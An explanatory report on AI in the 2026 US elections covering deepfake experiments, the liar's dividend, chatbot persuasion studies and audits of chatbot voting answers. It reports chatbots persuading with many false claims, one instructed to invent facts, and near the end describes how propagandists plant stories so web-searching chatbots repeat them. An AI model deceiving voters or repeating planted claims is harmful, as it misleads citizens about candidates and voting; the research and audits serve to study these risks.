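*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) examines votes on an issue instead of a candidate. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot initiative about federal housing assistance. Each participant then watched one of four videos, in which a real or AI-generated speaker argued for or against the initiative, and answered the same question again.

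Opinions changed about as much after the AI-generated videos as after the real ones. Only 16.4% of those who saw an AI-generated video correctly called it a deepfake. In KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), Banner says the result shows how successful deepfake disinformation operations could be.

The study does not support such a strong conclusion. No group answered the question twice without watching a video, so the researchers could not tell how much opinions would have changed anyway. They also counted a change in either direction as influence, even when someone turned against the initiative after watching a video in favour of it.

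If a video persuades nobody, but 20% of viewers happen to answer one point higher the second time and another 20% one point lower, the average change is zero. Ignoring the plus and minus signs raises the average to 0.4 points, and the video appears to have had an effect. A real and a synthetic video that were both useless would produce this same figure and appear equally influential.

Amacher and colleagues found no significant differences in how trustworthy, knowledgeable or persuasive the real and synthetic speakers seemed, which suggests that viewers accept a synthetic speaker about as readily as a real one. This is useful to a campaign that wants to save the cost of filming. The study did not test forged scandals, because the speakers in both kinds of video argued about a policy and neither kind showed a well-known politician saying something out of character.

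### Do voters punish the sponsor?

An AI-generated attack could also backfire. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Ken Paxton might have done better to quote James Talarico directly than to have an AI-generated Talarico speak, because voters of both parties distrust AI. Surveys provide strong evidence that people dislike such methods, but it is less clear that they punish the party that uses them.

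*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. It distinguishes between using AI to run a campaign, to reach voters and to deceive. Respondents objected most to deception, but parties that used it did not become significantly less popular. Deceptive uses did increase support for stricter regulation of AI. A party that benefits from a deepfake may therefore lose little support for using it, while some of the public's anger is directed at AI in general.

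Another possible risk for the sponsor is that voters ignore the message. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which AI disclaimers on real and fake videos made viewers more sceptical of the content. That would make an ad less useful to its sponsor, but it would be a backlash only if voters moved towards the candidate under attack.

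Opinions on the midterm ads differ. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that strategists and experts told Reuters in March that the ads seemed effective. One ad, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, showed a synthetic Talarico reading aloud from the real Talarico's old social media posts. Javaid's report in late November had a headline saying that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters.

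A good test of that ad would show it to some Texans, the same posts as plain text to others, and nothing to a third group. The text group is essential because Talarico really wrote the posts. If support for him fell equally in the ad and text groups, the posts caused the drop and the deepfake added nothing. The researchers should also ask participants about the sponsor, since an ad can lower support for both candidates.

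### Why survey results differ from election results

Participants in these experiments generally have to watch the video. Dobber and colleagues opened theirs with eight seconds of text asking for attention. On a phone, many people would have scrolled past within a second or two. Forced exposure therefore overstates the average effect of the clip appearing in someone's feed. It better indicates the effect on people who actually watch. The Warren experiment came closer to ordinary use by placing the fake among real stories.

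Most experiments also measure opinions within minutes of showing the clip, when the effect is probably near its peak. Participants have not yet heard a denial, talked to friends or seen the other side's ads. On the other hand, they see the clip once, from a stranger, whereas a voter might receive it several times from people they trust.

Experiments on famous politicians are less likely to find large effects, because most Americans already had an opinion of Warren or Pelosi and many knew enough about them to notice an uncharacteristic statement. Candidates for a city council or a judgeship are closer to Dan's fictitious politician. The experiments on national figures may therefore understate the danger in local races, which also have fewer reporters to expose a fake. The older fakes used by Hameleers and colleagues had voice actors and small visual faults, so those results may also understate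 what a current forgery can do.

### How much ordinary campaigning persuades

Deepfakes compete with conventional persuasion, most of which achieves little. In field experiments, campaigns contact a random selection of voters, and researchers compare them with voters who were not contacted. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments and, as Dobber and colleagues report, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had zero persuasive effect on American voters in general elections. Contact long before polling day often seemed to work at first, but the effect usually faded. Some campaigns did persuade people after identifying voters who were open to changing their minds.

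Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) likewise found small effects in 59 randomised experiments on presidential campaign ads, regardless of who made the ad or who watched it. The effects were small even though participants in these survey experiments had to watch the ads. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) summarises the research on political ads as finding small, uniform effects.

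The average effect of routine political ads is probably a fair starting point for estimating the effect of openly AI-generated attack ads, which make the same kinds of argument. The deepfake of Warren, too, was not significantly more damaging than the real attack ad in the same experiment. The average is a less reliable guide to the effect of a forged confession, because voters have usually heard an ordinary ad's message before, whereas a forgery can present them with a new scandal. Rare scandals may have effects that an average over hundreds of routine ads would hide.

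### From persuasion to votes: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a million people vote, 200,000 of them see an ad against candidate A, and the ad causes 0.7% of those viewers to switch from A to B. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to resemble an ordinary ad with a wide audience. A loses 1,400 votes, which lowers A's share of the vote by 0.14 percentage points. Because B gains every vote that A loses, the margin between them changes by 2,800 votes, or 0.28 points.

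In general, if *r* is the share of voters who see the ad, *s* the share of viewers who switch, and *k* the fraction of the effect that survives until they vote, the change in the margin is

*m* = 2 × *r* × *s* × *k*

The table keeps the audience at a fifth of voters and changes the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Change in A's share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 in 100 switch, and the effect lasts | 0.14 | 0.28 |
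| Half the effect fades before the vote | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Half fades, and corrections undo half of the rest | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 7 in 100 switch, and the effect lasts | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points and Arizona by 0.31. An ad with the effect in the first row could have reversed the result in Georgia but not in Arizona. If half of the effect had faded, the ad could have reversed neither result. Overturning a lead of two or three points would take a forgery about ten times as persuasive as the assumed ad (last row) that also reached a fifth of the electorate.

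Persuading one of A's supporters to stay at home would change the margin half as much as persuading them to switch to B, because B would gain no vote. This is one reason a fake withdrawal that endorses another candidate, like the forged Macri video in Buenos Aires, could do more damage than one that only discourages people from voting.

The calculation also assumes that viewers are as open to persuasion as the people in the experiments. This often overstates a forgery's effect, because much political material reaches people who have already made up their minds. Dobber and colleagues cite research showing that the Twitter users who engaged with Russian trolls were already highly polarised. A forger with a list of undecided voters' telephone numbers could change more votes while reaching far fewer people.

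## Experiments and surveys: whether people come to doubt what is real

Deepfakes can also lead people to reject genuine recordings. Liars can benefit from this mistake, and the argument for this "liar's dividend" has three premises: people know that convincing fakes exist; a politician caught on tape can therefore call the recording fake without sounding absurd; and enough people accept the excuse, or at least become unsure, to reduce the political damage from misconduct.

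The first premise is hard to dispute. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report that 22% of the Americans they surveyed in February 2021 had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022 the figure was 8%, although that group came from a different survey panel. Politicians have also tried the excuse, as the second premise predicts, but the third premise is uncertain.

### Politicians who called genuine recordings fake

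In July 2023 a recording spread in Sudan of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men giving controversial views on the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. Ardol posted a statement calling it AI-generated and argued that anyone could find samples of their voices online. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the public reaction and concludes that Ardol's denial deceived relatively fewer people than a real deepfake did. The liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake, seems to have been small in this case, though people who respond to a politician's posts are rarely typical of the public.

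Older cases did not involve AI. Schiff and colleagues mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. When asked about police violence in Catalonia in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos. Lawyers have since tried the same tactic in trials.

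*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that four days after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest but did not say which images he meant. Some of the images may well have been synthetic. But nobody can check the accusation without knowing which images it refers to, and it may cast doubt on genuine footage of the same riots.

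These cases can't show how well the excuse works, because nobody knows how much support Fouts or Ardol would have lost by admitting the truth.

### The American experiments of 2021 and 2022

Schiff and colleagues tested the excuse in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants saw a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of it.

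The researchers then added a response that the politician had never really given. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. Another blamed political opponents. A control group saw no response at all. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each response raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations:

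| Response | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Both denials worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the transcript said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read either denial. Blaming opponents raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party.

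The more reassuring result for video is less secure than it looks. The difference between text and video only just reached statistical significance in 2021, and by late 2022 one of the two excuses worked against video as well. Schiff and colleagues suggest this may be because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because the midterm elections had just heightened partisan feeling. They also point out that the politician denied the story in the text version but claimed the clip was a deepfake in the video version. The deepfake claim implies that someone went to the trouble of making one, so participants may have found it less plausible regardless of how persuasive video is.

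It is also unclear whether the excuses worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of the control group thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% of those who read one denial and 35% of those who read the other. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change in belief. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who stood up to the media.

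One experiment, which used only written scandals, compared the "nobody can tell" response with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The response did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage of 0.06 over the plain denial was not significant. A politician facing a written report may therefore gain about as much by saying "I never said that" as by claiming that nobody can tell what is true. This fits the view of Simon and colleagues that the excuse does not depend on AI. A plain denial sounds much weaker against video, because everyone can watch the clip, so the argument that deepfakes help liars depends mostly on what happens with recordings.

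### Does video evidence still hold up?

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) again tested the excuse that a real video is fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring through a speech. The participants learned that the politician was allegedly drunk, then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the video was a deepfake.

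Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.39 or 4.07 on a seven-point scale, depending on the politician. Those who read the apology gave ratings of 2.97 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, far larger than any in the American experiments. The claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the genuine video, although on average they remained fairly undecided.

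This is good evidence that the excuse can now work even against video, but the size of the effect is misleading. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the deepfake claim may have raised the ratings or the apology may have lowered them. Grohmann and colleagues found that the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference, which suggests that the apology was partly responsible. The participants also had no earlier opinion of the two politicians and could not vote for them.

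Both sets of experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Viewers now have better reasons to doubt a damaging clip, so video probably gives less protection against false denials than it did in 2021. If people come to think video is no harder to fake than a written story, a reasonable guess is that a liar could gain about 0.2 standard deviations by denying a video, the same as for text.

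Neither team tested audio alone. This is a serious gap, because Fouts was disputing audio tapes and Ardol's excuse relied on how easily a voice can be copied.

### Healthy caution and general cynicism

People may also decide that a recording is fake without any denial from the person in it. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video of him conceding the election was a deepfake (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*). During the Iran war of 2026, people mistook a genuine video from Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for an AI-generated one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*.

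More doubt is an improvement only if people mainly doubt fakes. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 clips, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are fake. The table compares the voter's starting point with two possible reactions to news about deepfakes. All the percentages are invented.

| | Genuine clips accepted | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips wrongly rejected | Fakes wrongly accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
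| Starting point | 80% | 40% | 198 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Healthy caution | 80% | 20% | 198 | 2 | 1.7 |
| General cynicism | 60% | 20% | 396 | 2 | 1.1 |

The cautious voter and the cynical voter catch the same number of fakes, but the cynic rejects another 198 genuine clips to do so. The last column measures discrimination, the ability to tell genuine from fake:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of genuine clips the person accepts, *F* is the share of fakes they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts genuine and fake clips equally often scores zero. The cynic's score is the same as at the start, because the cynic has become more suspicious but no better at telling genuine clips from fakes.

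### What warnings do to belief in genuine material

Ternovski and colleagues tested a general warning about deepfakes in two experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half a deepfake version. Above the clip, some participants read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

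The warning made people more likely to call the video a deepfake, whether or not it was one. On a seven-point scale, suspicion rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video. The difference between these increases was not significant, and there was no sign that the warning improved people's judgement.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

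The placement of the warning probably made these effects larger. A viewer who reads a warning directly above a video may reasonably take it as a hint about that video, even though the text does not say so. A newspaper article about deepfakes read a week earlier would give no such hint.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a warning separately from that of the material itself. In November 2023 they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute film about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. All participants then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated. Those who had seen the film called roughly four percentage points more items fake than those who had seen no film, and the effect was similar for genuine and false news. Their *d′*,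 a measure of how well they could tell genuine items from false ones, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 in the group without a film, so both groups were close to guessing.

The evidence for even this small rise in suspicion is weak. The main analysis treated each answer as independent, although each participant gave eight. When the researchers instead used a single score for each participant's tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly.

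Exposure to a deepfake may also reduce trust. The British experiment with the synthetic Barack Obama, which Vaccari and Chadwick report in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, also measured trust in news on social media. According to Good Authority, people who were unsure whether the video was real trusted such news less afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier trust. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to be unsure, so the unsure participants may already have differed from the others in ways that the earlier trust question missed.

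Lower trust does not always drive people away from the news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to show a random group of its readers how difficult it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had left. The researchers suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes multiply. Readers of a respected newspaper already have such a source, so people who get their news from strangers' posts may react differently.

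These experiments measured belief in particular items and trust in news. They do not show whether the doubt extends to elections. A voter who distrusts videos on Facebook may still trust the people who count the ballots.

### Why worry is not a measure of harm

In a Marist survey of March 2026, reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. When Siena University and The New York Times asked registered voters in May about AI in general, 16% said it was mostly good, 35% said it was mostly bad and 45% said neither. Among campaign consultants surveyed by their trade association, 65% named deepfakes as one of their three main worries about AI in campaigns, although 59% used AI at work at least weekly.

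Respondents to the Marist question were predicting something almost certain to happen, since a handful of false posts would be enough. Their answers don't show whether they had believed a fake or changed their vote because of one. People can also worry a great deal that others will be fooled while feeling safe from deception themselves. And worry can reduce the harm it is taken to indicate, by making people check suspicious videos.

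Concern was also high before convincing forgeries became easy to make. In a 2019 Pew survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90% of Americans said that altered images and videos caused confusion. The two surveys asked different questions, so the two figures do not show that concern has fallen. But the 2019 share was already so high that it had little room to rise as fakes became more common or more convincing.

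### Could the alarm itself reduce trust?

In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Stanford law professor Nate Persily says the main danger is bad actors dismissing real material as fake, rather than people falling for fakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell adds that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

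Experiments by Ternovski and colleagues and by Tulin and colleagues suggest that general alarm about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine material without helping them to recognise fakes. If so, public warnings could worsen the problem they describe. Ternovski and colleagues also searched five popular American news sites in 2021 and found about 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, of which 62.5% contained words such as "threat" or "danger". These figures are rough because the search also caught irrelevant articles.

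Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told The American Prospect (2026) that platforms should teach voters about deepfakes and help them spot AI-generated content. A study described in The Conway Daily Sun found that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Such training is useful if people still accept genuine clips, but they could also catch more fakes just by becoming cynical about all clips.

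Corrections of particular claims look more promising than general warnings. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check rejecting a politician's false denial removed the support gained from the denial, though that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people recognised false news better than true news, which suggests that voters need help trusting reliable reports as well as doubting unreliable ones.

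Saying nothing about deepfakes would also have a drawback, because a candidate who is the victim of a forgery needs voters to know that such forgeries exist. Schiff and colleagues point out that if voters refuse to believe politicians who call a video fake, they may not believe the innocent ones either.

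## Experiments and audits: persuasion and false answers by chatbots

Chatbots can mislead voters without forging anyone's face or voice. A campaign could set one up to argue for its candidate with invented facts, and an ordinary assistant can give a voter the wrong registration deadline. Researchers have studied such persuasion mainly in experiments and wrong answers in audits, in which they ask chatbots voters' questions and check the replies.

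### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest experiments, published in the journal *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

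OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in conversation and by 6.1 points with a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its experiments were much smaller.

The main purpose of the British experiments was to find out which choices by a model's developer or user make it more persuasive:

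| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the participant | 0.4 |
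| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift the participant's opinion, and used it to choose among the drafts. With this help, a small version of Meta's free Llama model shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from 6, and matched the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a private computer, without the safeguards on commercial chatbots.

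The small gain from tailoring supports earlier doubts about microtargeting. The number of checkable claims mattered much more. Models that made more of them persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Many of those claims were false, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or almost seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments contained about one inaccurate claim. An AI model with web search rated the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional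 fact-checkers.

The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. One model that the researchers told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce two dozen facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could remove many of the errors without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

### Conversations about candidates in three countries

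A 10-point change in agreement with a policy does not mean that 10% of voters change sides. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in Nature in the same month, came closer to measuring votes. Its experiments concerned the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, then rated the candidates on a single scale from 0 (fully for one) to 100 (fully for the other).

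| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups after the conversation (points) | Gap when the chatbot avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | – |
| Canada (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

In a commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points. The 2.9 in the table is the difference between two groups that chatbots had moved in opposite directions, so the average shift was smaller. The answers about voting also suggest a smaller shift. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than before. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

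The Canadian and Polish effects were much larger. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who talked to the rival chatbot. Americans had known Donald Trump as a politician for almost a decade, which may explain why they were harder to persuade. An extra experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters can have had a settled opinion, fits this explanation. In a small sample of 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those whom the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whom it urged to vote no.

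About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai. The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted slightly more likely to say they would vote, although most of these supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100%.

In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. The models may have learned from less accurate material about right-wing candidates, or the fact-checking may have been biased against such candidates. A voter who relies on a chatbot for facts about both candidates may get less reliable information about one of them.

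### Why paid conversations may overstate the effect

As in the deepfake experiments, the researchers decided what participants would see. At home, people can close the chat. A chatbot that openly campaigns for a candidate will also mostly attract people who already like that candidate, so the voters whose views it could change most are the least likely to use it.

Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after two exchanges and still collect the full fee, but they stayed for seven on average, a sign of real interest. The researchers still regard voluntary attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

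Other features of the experiments could have reduced the effects. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and users of a general assistant may not be on their guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds, as its title indicates, that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. This would handicap a campaign's own chatbot but might not affect a popular assistant with a hidden slant.

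As with a forgery, a chatbot's reach matters as much as its persuasiveness. Suppose a partisan chatbot raises its candidate's support by 5 percentage points among voters who talk to it, and a third of that increase lasts until the vote. If 1% of voters talk to it, the candidate gains one vote in 6,000. If the chatbot is an assistant that 20% of voters consult about the election, the gain is one vote in 300, enough to decide a very close race. The greater danger is therefore that a company, or someone with influence over it, will bias a product that people already use.

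The models have also changed since these experiments, which used, at best, the leading systems of early 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. A lack of persuasive skill is therefore less likely to limit such chatbots, but this finding does not show that voters will want to talk to them.

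### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Survey results on AI use for election information varied widely before the 2026 midterms. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Bode and Groome, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information related to the election. In an AP-NORC poll published the same month, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

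These figures are compatible. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, some of whom never will. It also asked about "AI", which could include the summaries that Google places above its search results, while Pew asked about chatbots. People who read those summaries may not think they are using a chatbot, so the Pew figure probably understates how many voters saw AI-generated answers.

*Caucus AI's Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 21% of voters under 35 planned to seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. Among the younger group, 69% expected to rely on social media.

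Most people seem to want facts from a chatbot. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined questions put to Grok and ChatGPT conversations donated by users. Between 5% and 18% of these were political, and users asked for information such as the date of an election much more often than for advice on how to vote.

Some voters do want advice from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from winning one of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over her fellow candidate Nithya Raman. Both women advanced and Pratt did not, so the advice did not affect the outcome the voter feared. An auditor could not mark the advice right or wrong as one could a polling date.

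### Wrong answers about how to vote

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that leading chatbots became more willing to answer election questions during 2026, which made their accuracy more important. Election rules differ by state and sometimes by county, and officials may change them between elections, so an answer that was correct in 2024 may cause someone to lose their vote in 2026.

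Kevin Greene of Princeton University led one of the more favourable audits. Bode and Groome report that it found chatbots and Google's AI summaries were right about 92% to 95% of the time on voter eligibility and on when, where and how to vote. Some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

In a test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, researchers entered popular Google searches, word for word, into seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the non-profit's founder, Gardner, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting procedure in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. It also reports that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

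Much of the difference between the two audits may be due to which products they tested. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven products gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of around 7%, which is within the Princeton range.

The companies objected to parts of the result or promised improvements, according to NPR's November report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The non-profit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website, which suggests that the choice of interface made little difference. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

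Failure rates in other audits ranged from 12% to 90%, largely because the audits counted different things. ISD tested six models on voting rules and counted incomplete answers as failures. Forum AI, whose study appears in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), asked four chatbots about the news more broadly and also judged their bias and choice of sources.

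| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greene | Inaccurate on voting procedure or eligibility | 5–8% |
| Gardner | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | A stated fact wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD, in English | Could mislead a voter | 12% |
| ISD, in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error about elections | nearly 36% |
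| Forum AI | Poor accuracy, bias or source selection on elections | 90% |

The rows on misleading answers matter most to a voter who wants to know how to cast a ballot. An incomplete answer may be harmless, or it may leave out the one document that the voter has to bring. Headlines often use the largest number available. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent". That figure is a maximum, so readers can infer little from it about the typical answer.

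Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a chatbot can improve its accuracy by declining hard questions if auditors score only the answers it gives. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A language gap had already appeared in 2024, when Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported inaccurate information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones. Those rates are far above most of the 2026 figures, but the questions and models were different, so the drop is only weak evidence of progress.

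A simple remedy would be for chatbots to refer voters to the officials who run the election. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that chatbots did so less than half of the time. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst who spoke at the conference that Bode and Groome describe, sees a wide communication gap between AI companies and election officials. An official who notices a chatbot giving out last year's deadline may not know whom to call.

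Misleading answers could do modest but real harm. If the 8% of adults in the Pew survey had each asked one question about voting procedure, and 5.9% of the answers could have misled them, about one adult in 200 would have received such an answer. Many of them asked about something else, and some would have checked the answer. None of the audits followed voters to see whether a wrong answer kept anyone from voting.

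### False stories planted for chatbots to find

Chatbots usually give wrong deadlines by accident, but propagandists can also try to make them repeat a particular lie. One way is to publish the lie on so many websites that it enters the training data for later models, as the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network apparently hopes to do. Another is to rely on chatbots that search the web. When a user asks about current events, these chatbots retrieve a few pages that match the question and write an answer from them. If a story is new and no reputable outlet has mentioned it, the planted pages may be the only ones that match.

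The second method can work within days, because nobody has to train a new model. The false accusation against James Talarico in October 2026, which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated, shows how quickly a lie can pass from a propaganda video into chatbot answers. The makers of the video may not have been aiming at chatbots, since it could also have reached voters directly.

The sources that chatbots cite suggest where a propagandist would want to place a story. In the test that Gardner describes, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations and national ones 10.8%. When researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, local news's share rose to 31%, while that of reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Partisan outlets supplied 8.3% of the citations for these questions. A small newspaper can therefore be more useful to an influence operation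 than its readership suggests. The Iranian operation with invented journalists got a column into a small Florida newspaper, although OpenAI did not report that the operation was targeting chatbots.

Social media posts seem to be a less promising route. They made up 6% of citations over the whole test, but in October the AI products cited them far less, and campaign websites received about two and a half times as many citations as all social platforms combined.

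Audits give only a rough idea of how often chatbots repeat false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In the election audits of 2026, by contrast, chatbots almost never endorsed well-known conspiracy theories. The audits used different models and questions, but the gap may be partly because newer false stories have fewer published rebuttals.

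The NewsGuard figure measures how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading online, whoever started them, so it does not separate out planted stories. To measure planting, auditors would have to start with stories traced to a propaganda network, ask chatbots about them soon after publication, and check whether the answers cite the network's own pages. They would also need to repeat the questions after fact-checkers had responded, because a lie that disappears from the answers within a day does much less damage than one that lasts until the vote.

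## Detection tests: how well people and software recognise fakes

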